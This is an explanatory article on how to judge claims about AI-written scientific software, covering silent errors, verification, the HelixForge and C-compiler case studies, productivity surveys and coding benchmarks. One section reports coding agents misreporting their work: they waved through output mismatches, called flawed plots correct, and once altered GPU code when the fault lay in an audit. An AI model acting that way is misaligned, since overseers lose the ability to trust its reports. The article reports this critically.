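# Judging "vibe coding" claims in scientific software: how to tell a working tool from a demonstration

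## Vibe coding, scientific software, and what separates a tool from a demonstration

In vibe coding, a person tells an AI system in plain language what a program should do, runs the result, and asks for changes until it looks right, reading little or none of the code. The AI is a large language model, usually working as a coding agent, which writes, runs and revises code over many steps towards a stated goal. Scientists and engineers now make scientific software this way, including data analyses, simulations and graphics. The output is used as evidence in papers and as numbers in designs. Some of these programs work and others only appear to, and the person who asked for the program often cannot tell which.

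### What the term covers

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and a former head of AI at Tesla, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025. Martin Fowler's *Vibe Coding* (2026) reprints the post in full. Karpathy described dictating requests to a coding tool, accepting every change without reading it, and pasting error messages back in without comment. If the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He claimed only that this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects" and that the result "mostly works".

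The defining feature of vibe coding is that the developer does not read the code. In March 2025, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that if a developer has reviewed, tested and understood all the code, it is not vibe coding, even if a model wrote every line. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on the practice, makes the same distinction. Fowler calls the supervised kind "agentic programming" and regrets that so many people now use the catchier "vibe coding" for both.

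Researchers use "vibe coding" in both a broad and a strict sense. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 sources and arrived at two definitions. The minimum definition requires only that the developer states the intent in natural language and that a model writes and revises the code. The stricter one adds that the developer skips most line-by-line review and accepts or rejects the program by how it behaves. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) includes five styles of work under the term, including unconstrained automation and test-driven development, and *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026) counts agent work with human checkpoints as a subset.

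The practice varies just as much. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, analysed five videos, about eight and a half hours in total, made by programmers of their self-described vibe coding sessions. The programmers scanned the code, tested the application and edited by hand. Such a small sample of people who could already program is a poor guide to how common this checking is, but Karpathy himself told Willison that he rarely goes "full out" and more often still looks at the code.

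The scientists Jones (2026) interviewed for *Vibe coding for science*, in *Nature*, fall along the same range. Rosemarie Wilton, a molecular biologist at Argonne National Laboratory with no coding experience, uses AI tools to try out ways of processing data on viruses in waste water. If one works well, she would ask the laboratory's data scientists to code it properly before any results went to the state health department. Tim Hobbs, a theoretical physicist at the same laboratory, vibe-codes to find promising mathematical approaches and checks the code behind anything important. The genomicist Manuel Corpas built ClawBio, a library of bioinformatics routines for AI agents, in two days. People downloaded it 5,000 times in two weeks, and some researchers who tested it were horrified by misleading outputs that included bad medical advice. At the far end of the range, The Transmitter's *Should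 neuroscientists ‘vibe code’?* uses the term for work with agents but calls for every line of research code to have a named person who can defend it, which is close to the opposite of what Karpathy described.

So we can't tell from a project's label whether anybody read the code. Even if we knew, we couldn't conclude from that whether the program works, because people miss faults in code they read, and unread code can be correct.

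### Why a wrong number looks like a right one

A vibe coder judges a program by running it. This is a reasonable test for a web page, because anyone can see whether a button works. But a scientific program returns a number or a curve, and users generally run it because they don't know the answer, so running it may not show them whether the result is correct.

Richard Morey, a psychologist at Cardiff University who studies statistics, gave Jones an example of a silent error, a wrong result that comes with no crash or warning. Morey asked an AI tool for a graphical display of how sensitive an experiment is at different sample sizes, based on a t-test, a standard check on whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. The results were labelled "t-test", but Morey found that the code used a z-test, a simpler relative that assumes the spread of the data is known in advance. With 100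 measurements the two tests hardly differ, because the usual threshold for a significant result is 1.98 standard errors in a t-test and 1.96 in a z-test. With five measurements the t-test's threshold rises to 2.78, while the z-test's stays at 1.96. The display would therefore look fine to anyone who tried it on large samples, but it would be wrong on small ones.

Catching a silent error takes an oracle, the software tester's word for any means of knowing what the right output is. A trusted program can serve, or an exact solution, or a measurement. A small case shows how this works. Take a metal rod of length L with both ends in ice water. Its temperature u at position x and time t follows the heat equation,

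∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x²,

where α, the diffusivity, expresses how quickly heat spreads through the metal. A simple program replaces the rod with 21 evenly spaced points and updates each one from its neighbours, over and over, in short steps of time Δt:

new uᵢ = uᵢ + (α Δt / Δx²) (uᵢ₋₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₊₁).

Twenty-one points have 20 gaps between them, so the spacing Δx should be L/20. If the code uses L/21 instead, the simulated heat spreads about 10 per cent too fast, because (21/20)² is 1.1025. The program still runs and draws a smooth hump that sinks towards zero, as expected for a cooling rod. But when the middle of the rod should have cooled from 100 degrees to 50, the program gives a little under 47, a difference nobody would see in the plot.

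For one starting condition there is an exact answer to compare with. If the temperature begins as half a sine wave, 100 degrees in the middle and zero at the ends, then at any later time it is

u(x, t) = 100 sin(πx/L) e^(−απ²t/L²).

Comparing the program with this formula is verification, which means checking that the code correctly solves its intended equation. Before the comparison, the tester has to set a tolerance, the largest difference they will accept. With a tolerance of half a degree, the faulty program fails at once.

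Validation, by contrast, checks whether the results agree with the real world well enough for the purpose. Here the oracle is a row of thermometers along an actual rod. A real rod also loses heat through its sides, which the equation leaves out, so a program with no mistakes can pass verification and fail validation. A program can also fail verification and pass validation, which is worse. Suppose the user does not know α and adjusts it until the faulty program matches the thermometers. The match will be excellent, but the fitted diffusivity will be about 9 per cent too low, and the user may then use that figure in another calculation.

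The rod is an easy case because its solution is a known formula. There is no such formula for a turbine blade whose conductivity changes with temperature. The tester may have a reference program (an established one whose output they are willing to trust), a few measurements, or neither. According to *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a systematic review, developers of scientific software usually validate it, but subtle faults can go undetected because testing isn't systematic.

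### Some input, or every input

When someone posts a plot from a new program and says that it works, the plot supports a claim of this form:

there is some input x for which the output is correct.

That is a demonstration. A person who wants to rely on the program needs a different claim:

for every input x in a stated range, either the output is correct or the program stops with a clear error.

A working tool is a program that meets this second standard for users other than its maker. Its range of use is the stated range, which covers settings and purposes as well as data.

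*Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025), an annotated account of a talk Karpathy gave in June 2025, records his version of the distinction as "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()". In programming, any() returns true if at least one result in a list is true, and all() returns true only if every result is. In the talk, *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy described a 2013 ride around Palo Alto in a self-driving car. The ride lasted about half an hour, nobody had to intervene, and he concluded that self-driving was imminent. He told the audience that engineers were still working on it twelve years later.

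One good run proves the first claim, but proving the second by runs alone would mean covering the whole range. That is seldom possible, since a program with six settings, each with ten plausible values, has a million combinations. The case for a tool therefore has to rest on well-chosen tests and some reason to think that untested inputs behave like the tested ones. For the rod, theory provides such a reason. It predicts that halving the spacing should cut the error to about a quarter, provided the time steps shrink to match, and a tester who sees that happen has learned something about spacings that nobody tried. A single silent error inside the range refutes the claim, and the maker must then either fix the code or state a narrower range.

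The standard is achievable because a tool doesn't have to handle every input, as long as it recognises the ones it can't handle and reports an error. When αΔt/Δx² exceeds one half, the update rule for the rod breaks down, and the temperatures swing from point to point in swings that grow without limit. Suppose the demonstration ran with that ratio at 0.25. A user who halves the spacing to get a finer picture, but keeps the same time step, raises the ratio to 1. A working tool would check the ratio and report an error instead of running.

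A demonstration can still be useful. The climate researcher Zeke Hausfather, another of Jones's interviewees, had an AI tool turn global temperature records into a three-dimensional animation that he did not know how to make himself. The code only has to be right for that set of records, and anyone can compare the animation with them. If code is meant for a single input and someone has checked its output, a successful demonstration also shows that the code works for its intended use.

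### How good is human-written scientific code?

Much human-written scientific software would also fail the second standard, and a fair judgement of AI-written code has to take that into account. In a classic study, *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?*, Hatton and Roberts (1994) compared nine commercial packages for processing seismic data, the echoes from underground rock that oil companies use to decide where to drill. Rival firms had written the packages independently in Fortran, from the same or similar published specifications. Every package ran the same data through the same sequence of 14 published algorithms, with a 46-page document fixing the settings, and the experimenters compared the results at each stage (Hatton, 1997, *The T-Experiments*).

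After the first stage, which only reads the data from tape and converts its format, the packages agreed to about 0.001 per cent, as closely as the arithmetic allowed. By the fourth stage they differed by about 8 per cent, and between the sixth and tenth stages the difference jumped to between 30 and 100 per cent. In the final picture, which a geologist examines, it was around 100 per cent. Agreement had fallen from six significant figures to one, in an industry that relied on two or three for some of its deductions. Hatton judged that this could put a 20-million-dollar well in the wrong place.

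The causes were ordinary programming mistakes. Throughout the processed data, the experimenters found traces shifted by one or two time samples, the mark of off-by-one errors like the one in the rod. Several times they also reported a discrepancy to the package's developers. Each time, the developers found a fault that had been there for some time, and correcting it removed the discrepancy. Hardware and compilers could not explain much of the loss, because the same package gave results that agreed to four figures on different machines. No single package was to blame, since different packages disagreed with the rest at different stages.

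The experiment could measure only how much the packages disagreed, not how wrong they were, because nobody had the true picture of the rock and packages that agree can share a mistake. It is also more than thirty years old. Still, the packages came from an industry whose quality standards Hatton and Roberts rated as better than average. In a later paper, Hatton wrote that released software typically contains 1 to 10 defects per thousand lines, and that researchers had mostly counted defects and rarely measured their effect on results.

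In a smaller case from chemistry, one such defect made software give wrong results on some computers. To work out the structure of a new molecule, chemists calculate the nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) signals, known as chemical shifts, that each candidate structure should give, and see which set fits the measured ones. The Willoughby-Hoye scripts, which are short Python programs, automate part of this by collecting numbers from the many files that the calculation produces. In 2019 Jayanti Neupane, Philip Williams and colleagues were using them on compounds from a cyanobacterium when they noticed that the calculated shifts depended on the computer's operating system. ChemistryViews reports that the team then tried the scripts on Windows 10, Ubuntu 16 and two versions of macOS, and got wrong results on Ubuntu and one of the macOS versions. The scripts needed their files in a particular order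 but took them in whatever order the operating system listed them, so on some machines they combined numbers that did not belong together.

The fix sorts the files and warns the user of possible problems. Correcting the published record is harder, because the team thought that a significant number of articles could be affected, and articles seldom state which operating system the chemists used. The scripts had given correct answers to everyone who ran them on a suitable operating system. The operating system was therefore an input, but nobody had thought to include it in the range of inputs.

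Both times, people found the fault by comparing results that should have matched, from nine packages in one case and four operating systems in the other, rather than by examining a single output closely. Long use had not exposed the seismic faults, so a program's age and reputation are weaker evidence of its correctness than they seem. Comparing results takes time, and AI tools now produce code much faster than anyone can check it this way. *Scientific Software in the Age of Vibe Coding* (2026), which draws on surveys and focus groups of scientists who program, warns that the growing use of these tools will strain existing ways of checking scientific software.

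## Reading the claim: what was built, by whom, and measured how

Testing a program can take weeks, but an hour spent reading the claim about it is sometimes enough to settle the matter. The claim for HelixForge, a program that edits DNA sequencing data, is typical. Its developers built it with AI agents in about a month, and they report that it runs about 60 times faster than the standard tool overall and about 99 times faster at the editing itself. The claim appears in *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues), a field report that OpenAI staff assembled in July 2026. Both speedups come from real measurements, but they cover much less than a quick reader would assume.

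### Taking a claim apart

Nobody can check "AI built a tool that is 60 times faster" as it stands. It has to become several smaller statements first, and these questions produce most of them:

- What does the program do? A phrase like "builds Linux" covers several stages, and another program may be carrying out one of them.
- Over what range of use did anyone test it? The features on the project's page are often a longer list than the features in the test.
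- How much human work went in? Writing the tests and rejecting bad versions count, even if no human typed any code.
- What did the developers compare it with? The rival's version, settings and hardware all matter.
- Who did the measuring, and can anyone else repeat it?
- How many attempts failed?

The last of these questions is the hardest to answer from outside. If agents succeed at a certain kind of project one time in ten and 80 groups try it, about eight will succeed and write about it. Nine groups would be enough to produce about eight accounts if agents succeeded nine times in ten. Someone who reads only the accounts can't tell which success rate is the real one.

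In claims about speed, "faster" may refer to the program or to its development. A program's speed is measured against another program, but the baseline for development speed is the time the same people would have needed without AI, which hardly anyone measures. Development speed also depends on when the work is considered finished. Philip Ewels, a contributor to the field report, used agents to combine 15 quality-control tools for RNA data into one program. The initial work took days, and getting the output to match the original tools took another month.

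### HelixForge

Variant callers are programs that search sequencing data for mutations. Testing one requires a genome whose mutations are already known, and few human genomes have been documented thoroughly enough. One workaround is to insert mutations at recorded places in real sequencing data, then check the variant caller's results against that record. The data consist of short stretches of DNA text called reads, each aligned to a position on a reference genome. BamSurgeon, the standard tool for inserting mutations, edits the reads at each chosen site and then realigns them, running a chain of other programs for every mutation. HelixForge edits the reads in place on a graphics processor (GPU) and does not realign them.

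Mamad Ahangari, Varun Goyal and Hassan Masoudi of MinosAI developed HelixForge with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and its coding agent Codex. For the benchmark, they gave both programs the same task of making 100 single-letter substitutions and five short insertions or deletions in a 10-million-base region of chromosome 20 from one donor, HG005. The table shows the average times, and its middle row is the total minus the editing step.

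| | BamSurgeon | HelixForge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing step | 1,556.9 s | 15.8 s | 98.6 |
| Everything else | 52.7 s | 11.2 s | 4.7 |
| Total | 1,609.6 s | 27.0 s | 59.6 |

Users wait for the whole run, so 59.6 is the speedup that matters to them. The developers consider 98.6 the cleaner comparison because it leaves out finalization work that both programs share. But the middle row shows that finalization took nearly five times as long in BamSurgeon, so it can't have been the same work under the same conditions. If HelixForge had also needed 52.7 seconds for it, its total would have been 68.5 seconds and the speedup about 23. More than half of the headline figure therefore depends on faster finalization, which the developers do not explain.

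The hardware also differed. HelixForge ran on an NVIDIA H200, an expensive data-centre GPU, while BamSurgeon ran on an ordinary processor that the developers do not name. The ratio therefore combines the benefits of a better method and a more powerful machine, and the published numbers are not enough to separate the two. A laboratory considering a switch would learn more from the cost per genome on each machine. It is also unclear whether the team timed the original BamSurgeon or a repaired version. Before building HelixForge, they had agents repair faults in the BamSurgeon workflow and used the result as a reference for later comparisons.

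The figures for whole genomes are projections. A human genome has about 3.1 billion bases, or 310 regions of 10 megabases, so the developers multiplied each program's running time for one region by 310. That gives 5.8 days for BamSurgeon and 2.3 hours for HelixForge on one H200. Multiplying both times by the same number leaves the ratio at 59.6, so the projection adds no evidence to the benchmark. It assumes that every region takes as long as the one tested and receives about as many mutations. BamSurgeon starts a new chain of programs for each mutation, so its running time should increase with the number of mutations.

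In the most dramatic comparison, the developers project that 3,200 genomes would take about 51 years with BamSurgeon and six weeks with HelixForge. But the BamSurgeon figure is for a single worker, and the HelixForge figure is for eight H200s in parallel. BamSurgeon can also run regions in parallel. With 310 workers, one for each region, it would finish a genome in the time it needs for one region, a little under 27 minutes.

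The accuracy results are more persuasive because they don't depend on the hardware. For each mutation, the user requests a frequency, the share of reads at that site that should carry it. The mean error in that frequency was 0.076 with BamSurgeon and 0.034 with HelixForge. HelixForge reproduced every requested mutation, while BamSurgeon reproduced 99.7 per cent. For insertions and deletions, the correlation between requested and observed frequency was 0.80 with BamSurgeon and 0.99 with HelixForge, but each run included only five of them.

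The developers also checked for signs that reads had been edited. BamSurgeon's second alignment leaves a distinctive pattern in the mapping quality of edited reads, a score for how confidently the aligner placed them. BamSurgeon's output had about 1,971 reads with this pattern per run, and HelixForge's had 0.4. This is an improvement for anyone who wants realistic data, but a count near zero was expected because HelixForge skips the second alignment. The measure would not detect a different trace that editing reads in place might leave.

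According to its developers, HelixForge can also insert structural, copy-number and cancer-type mutations. The benchmark contained none of these.

Nobody outside MinosAI has published a repeat of the measurements in the field report. The source code is proprietary, so outsiders can't read it or time it on their own machines. Academics can submit data to the company's hosted service and check whether it returns the right mutations, which is a useful test. The service is limited to non-commercial academic use, so a company can't use it to evaluate HelixForge.

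On this one task, with these two machines, HelixForge was much faster than BamSurgeon and came closer to the requested frequencies, but the results do not establish the same gain for other donors, other kinds of mutation or whole genomes. The developers call the benchmark "a focused engineering measurement". Neither 98.6 nor 59.6 measures AI's contribution, because nobody built a version of HelixForge without AI. The researchers' known contributions were choosing the order of the work, setting the acceptance criteria and judging whether the output looked realistic to a geneticist.

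### Eight projects that worked

HelixForge is one of eight case studies in the field report, nearly all from biology. The projects range from modernising how one library is built and released to rewriting whole packages in another programming language. Li and colleagues collected accounts from groups that had already completed a project; they did not commission the projects or set a common protocol. They asked each group about topics including the human role, the evidence and the obstacles. They then put the accounts into a common format and checked them for internal consistency and, where feasible, against public files. They did not independently reproduce every benchmark, and they ask readers to treat the results as reported by the contributors.

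A group that gave up halfway had nothing to submit, so the report can't be used to estimate how often such projects succeed. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the cases a selected view of current practice. They had no prospective records of time or effort, only the contributors' judgement. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome because it sells coding agents, and its employees wrote or co-wrote three of the eight cases, but several contributors used Claude Code, a competitor's product.

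Developers do report a few of their failures. MHCflurry, a program that predicts which protein fragments immune cells can detect, relied on an ageing machine-learning library. In early 2025 Sergey Feldman tried to move it to a newer one using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. He converted one component in a week, then gave up. He and his colleagues completed the job with newer agents between January and March 2026, and Feldman now thinks it was "practically impossible" before Claude Opus 4.5 or an equivalent GPT model. Ewels also reports unsuccessful attempts in 2025. Disclosures like these make a success more believable. It also helps to know the date and model of any failure, because a failure in early 2025 is poor evidence of what agents can do now.

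The report's most useful finding, which contributors reached across the projects, is that an agent's assessment of its own work was not reliable evidence that the work was complete. Ewels's agents usually noticed when their output differed from the original tool's, but declared the difference acceptable. James Ferguson, who used agents to expand a plotting library called kuva, found that they would say a plot looked correct when its labels overlapped or an axis was wrong. He now inspects more than 900 test plots by eye. At MinosAI, the team refused to accept an agent's word that all tests had passed, and agents there once altered HelixForge's GPU code when the fault lay in an audit.

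In seven of the eight projects, people decided when the work was finished. The exception was HI.SIM, a program that simulates DNA reads. An agent made it about 31 per cent faster with essentially no help after the first prompt, and built its own benchmarks and checks. But the new program's output had to match the old one's byte for byte, so the agent did not have to interpret what counted as correct.

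Selection bias is unlikely to explain this finding. Groups with a finished project had reason to speak well of their agents, and most did, yet they would not rely on an agent's own report of the result. The models dated from 2025 and the first half of 2026, and later ones may report on their own work more accurately. Until someone shows that they do, a statement that "the agent ran its tests and they all passed" is a reason to check what those tests cover.

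### A compiler that builds Linux

Outsiders test showcase projects in ordinary software engineering more than they test scientific programs, so these projects show more clearly how well a claim holds up when strangers run the code. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that a team of AI agents had written a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into processor instructions. Carlini reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on it through nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor. According to *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026), Anthropic also reported that it passed 99 per cent of the "torture tests" for GCC,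 the established free compiler.

Descriptions of the human role vary. Carlini wrote that the agents worked "without active human intervention". Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) describes "minimal supervision", and InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) qualifies the claim in its headline. All of these are defensible, because the human work came mostly before the agents' sessions. Carlini designed and built the test harness, the environment and the feedback that let the agents continue without him, according to *Link* (2026), a summary of his post. The $20,000 covered use of the model, but not his time or the work of the people who wrote GCC's tests.

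Anthropic published the compiler's code, so outsiders could build it and try it within days. One of them compared it with GCC on two identical virtual machines, using the Linux kernel and SQLite, a widely used database. *Source* (2026), a summary of the test, reports that Claude's compiler translated every C source file in the kernel but failed at linking, the stage that joins the translated pieces into one program. *CCC vs GCC*, which gives the test results, lists 42.5 minutes for Claude's compiler on the kernel and 73.2 for GCC, but these times don't show that Claude's compiler was faster, because it stopped before it had produced a kernel.

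Carlini's claim can be true despite this failure. A compiler that fails at the last stages can still help build a working kernel if other tools handle those stages. Even in the outside test, GCC had to handle the code that starts the machine. So "can build Linux" is a claim about a combination of tools, and judging it requires knowing what each one did.

SQLite compiled and gave correct results, but it ran between 737 and 158,000 times slower than the version compiled with GCC, according to the same summary. Much of the slowdown came from the compiler repeatedly moving values out to memory instead of keeping them in registers, the processor's small and very fast stores. Another tester used a program that simulates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer. *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* reports that the output was correct in every case, and that the program ran only 2.76 times slower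 than GCC's optimised version and 12 per cent faster than GCC's unoptimised version. Both tests compared Claude's compiler with GCC, yet the slowdown differed by a factor of several hundred or more. A single speed ratio for a compiler, or for a simulation code, depends as much on the test program as on the tool.

Outsiders also found that the compiler doesn't always stop with an error when a working tool should. Chips and Cheese's satirical review, *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, shows it compiling code with incompatible types that GCC rejects. A programmer who relies on the compiler to catch such mistakes would get no warning. The 99 per cent pass rate doesn't show whether the remaining tests ended in an error message or in a program that ran and was wrong.

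Carlini had conceded much of this in his original post. He listed limits that he had tried and failed to remove, including the lack of a compiler for the 16-bit code that x86 machines use to boot. He also wrote that the compiler's output, with every optimisation turned on, was less efficient than GCC's with none. This was too pessimistic for the Turing machine simulator. And he disclosed that earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. As a test of how far agents could get, the project succeeded. Simon Willison noted in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. The claim became misleading when people repeated "built a compiler that compiles Linux" without the list of limits and took the compiler for a replacement for GCC.

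### When the maker says it works

Most vibe-coded programs never get this attention. Often the only evidence is the maker's own report that the tool works and saved a lot of time. Two large studies give some idea of how reliable such reports are.

In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) analysed answers collected in July and August 2025 from 868 scientists who program. Those who used AI tools rated statements such as "I complete programming tasks faster when using this tool" from 1 to 5, and each scientist's average rating was their score for perceived productivity. The best single predictor of the score was how many lines of generated code the scientist usually accepted at once. The correlation was 0.31, so it accounted for about 9.6 per cent of the variation in scores. One of the statements was about producing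 more lines of code, which might have created the correlation by itself, but without that statement the correlation was still 0.28.

Scientists who made less use of testing, code review and version control also felt more productive, on average. The relationship depended on experience, and the fitted equation shows how. Let P be a respondent's score for using such practices, and let E be the base-10 logarithm of their years of programming plus one. Then

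predicted productivity score = 4.450 − 0.217 P − 0.554 E + 0.207 P E.

Each additional point of P therefore changes the prediction by −0.217 + 0.207 E. The change is about −0.15 for someone with one year of experience and almost zero for someone with ten. So the tendency to feel more productive with fewer checks appears among beginners, who are also least able to spot a fault by reading the code. But the effect is weak, and the equation explains only 4 per cent of the variation.

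The survey did not measure whether respondents' code was correct. Scientists who accept long blocks of code may get more done, and some said they use a long block as a skeleton and rewrite it. The respondents were volunteers, mostly early in their careers and at American universities, and most used ChatGPT in a browser rather than a coding agent. The paper's first title, *More code, less validation*, suggested a stronger result than the data support, and the current title is more neutral. The survey does show that respondents who accepted more code tended to feel more productive, but that feeling is not evidence that anyone checked the code.

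A second paper from the same survey, *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026), classified 506 written accounts of a single task and how the scientist had judged the result. In 52.8 per cent of them the scientist ran the code. Only 7.5 per cent mentioned comparing the output with a known result, 2.8 per cent mentioned automated tests, and 2 per cent had another person look at it. People may have done more than they wrote down. But their confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to which checks they described, or how many. It correlated with their confidence in the AI tool (0.33) and their confidence that they could have done the task alone (0.30). A scientist's stated confidence is therefore a poor guide to how they checked the result, and it is more useful to ask what they compared the output with.

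Records of developers' activity avoid the problem of self-report. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined public data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared what happened next. With autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together, commits (saved bundles of changes to the code) rose by 180 per cent, the number of projects developers worked on by 50 per cent, and releases (the numbered versions a project publishes) by only 30 per cent. The contrast is sharper for interactive agents alone, with 741 per cent more lines of code and 20 per cent more releases.

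Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, the code that AI produces and the human effort that follows are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version with a single stage shows what that implies. Let C be the amount of code and H the amount of human effort, give them equal weight, and set both to 1 at the start. With this elasticity, output is

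Y = (½ C⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If C grows without limit while H stays at 1, the first term vanishes and Y approaches the cube root of 2, about 1.26, so unlimited free code would raise output by only 26 per cent. The full model has several stages, and better agents could take over some of the human work, so the limit is not permanent.

These effects were measured for general software, with tools available between 2022 and 2026, and developers chose for themselves whether to adopt the tools. To address this self-selection, the researchers checked that adopters and their matches had followed similar trends beforehand, and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Their data don't measure quality directly, and released software can be as wrong as a draft. But the study does show that the size of a claimed gain depends greatly on what is counted. A developer who truthfully reports writing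 nearly three times as much code may have published only slightly more software. Publication also doesn't show that anyone wants the software. In the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

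## What benchmarks say about AI-written scientific code

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed grading rule. Its results include failures as well as successes, so they can provide a success rate, which accounts of finished projects can't. A claim that an agent has completed a certain kind of task is plausible if current agents complete half of such tasks, but it needs much stronger evidence if they complete one in fifty.

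That rate is only a starting estimate. It measures how often a model succeeded on other people's tasks under their rules, not whether a particular program works. A few good tests of the program itself soon count for more. Scores also go out of date quickly, and in 2026 a summer figure could be badly wrong by autumn.

### Repairs to established scientific code

*AInsteinBench* (Duston, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on scientific code by giving them work that the maintainers of established packages have already done. Its 244 tasks come from six packages: PySCF (quantum chemistry), Qiskit (quantum computing), OpenMM (molecular dynamics), RDKit (molecular structure), the Einstein Toolkit (simulations in general relativity) and AMReX (fluid dynamics and similar problems).

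Most tasks start from a pull request (a proposed code change) that the maintainers accepted. The researchers restore the package to its state before the change and give the agent a description of the problem. The tests that came with the change must fail on the old code and pass on the maintainers' version, and the agent succeeds if its own repair passes them. When a change adds a function, the description includes the function's name and inputs so that the agent doesn't have to guess what the tests will call. For the Einstein Toolkit, the researchers delete part of a module and ask the agent to write it again. They then run a simulation with the new code and compare the output with stored reference data. Specialists reviewed every task and corrected tests that would accept a wrong repair or reject a correct one.

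Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 44.0 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro scored 42.8 per cent, and the much older GPT-4o scored 7.0. Opus 4.5 solved 59.3 per cent of the easy tasks and 30.2 per cent of the hard ones. Its results also varied by package, from 67.6 per cent on Qiskit to 19.6 per cent on RDKit, where many tasks depend on the three-dimensional shape of a molecule. These scores are from December 2025, and the errors behind them are now more informative than the scores themselves.

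The best models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Opus 4.5, found the right files in more than 70 per cent of their attempts, but often then got the science wrong. In one relativity task, the agent's code omitted an absolute value and the limit of a formula as n approaches zero. Correcting two lines brought the simulation into agreement with the reference. In a chemistry task, the repair failed to conserve the number of electrons when that number was odd.

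A Qiskit task shows how plausible such an error can look. An operation on one quantum bit is a 2×2 matrix U, and Qiskit's routine for approximating it works with the matching rotation in three dimensions,

Rᵢⱼ = ½ tr(σᵢ U σⱼ U†),

where the σ are three fixed matrices. Replacing U with −U leaves R unchanged, because U appears twice and the minus signs cancel. A program that converts U to a rotation and back can therefore return −U. No measurement on that quantum bit alone would reveal the difference, but it matters once a second quantum bit controls the operation. Agents struggled to see why the conversion was necessary and what it lost.

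Duston and colleagues acknowledge that a package's tests are an imperfect check on whether code is correct, and that packages with few tests could not be included in the benchmark. Each task also had to run on a few processors, which ruled out long simulations and code that relies heavily on GPUs.

*SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, measures how much the tests an agent runs can miss. It has 119 tasks from 98 packages in 20 fields, each with two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests while it works. The hidden tests, which change things like the scale of the data, the order of the inputs or the boundary conditions, run only after the agent submits its repair. A task counts as solved only if every hidden test passes.

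Claude Opus 5, working in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, passed the visible tests on 115 of 119 tasks (96.6 per cent) but solved 57 (47.9 per cent). If all 57 correct repairs passed the visible tests, about 50 per cent of the repairs that passed were correct, compared with 48 per cent of all repairs. Passing was therefore almost no evidence that a repair was correct, because nearly every wrong repair passed too. A vibe coder who tries a program on the example used to build it has similarly little evidence that the program works.

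On average, Opus 5's repairs passed 75.1 per cent of a task's hidden tests, so many of the failed ones must have been right for some inputs and wrong for others. Xu and colleagues sorted 58 of its failures by cause. In 24 the agent had misunderstood the scientific concept, in 21 it had repaired one part of the system and left other parts inconsistent with it, and in 11 its repair handled the case it had seen but not related ones. Only two merely patched the visible symptom.

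### Whole research tasks

Scientists vibe-code more often to carry out an analysis than to repair an established package. Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark led by researchers at Stanford University, has 70 tasks drawn from scientists' own work. For example, an agent might have to classify lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drain, or work out the properties of the early universe from maps of the microwave sky. Each task has its own tests, which grade the finished product in a separate environment from the one where the agent worked.

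When version 0.1 of *Terminal-Bench-Science* came out in August 2026, Terminal-Bench reported a best score of 30.0 per cent, by Claude Opus 5. By late October, Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the benchmark listed GPT-6 Astra at 68.1 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 at 63.3 per cent, both released in September. Anyone who doubted a claim that autumn because "agents fail 70 per cent of the time" was using an outdated figure.

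The task selection probably exaggerates the jump. The researchers accepted only 70 of 920 proposed tasks, rejected those that leading systems already solved easily, and calibrated the difficulty against Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This lowered those two models' scores in particular, without affecting later models in the same way. A low score on a new benchmark therefore partly reflects task selection, but GPT-6 Astra's successes on the same tasks are real.

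Engineering is less well covered. Nine of the 70 tasks come from the engineering sciences. In one of them, the agent has to locate a crack in a real component with the help of a finite-element model, which divides the component into small pieces and calculates how each responds to a load. GPT-6 Astra's score on the nine tasks was 70.4 per cent, with a stated uncertainty of 8.8 points. Each model attempted every task three times, so the score represents 19 successes in 27 attempts, and the usual formula gives

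√(0.704 × 0.296 / 27) ≈ 0.088.

*SWE-bench Science* has five tasks from civil engineering, three from mechanics and one from aerospace, each attempted three times. Treating the 27 attempts as independent understates the uncertainty, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If attempts at the same task always had the same outcome, there would be only nine independent results and the uncertainty would be about 15 points. Nine tasks are too few to estimate a success rate for finite-element or fluid-dynamics code, so someone judging a vibe-coded solver has to rely almost entirely on tests of the solver itself.

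### Programs built from nothing

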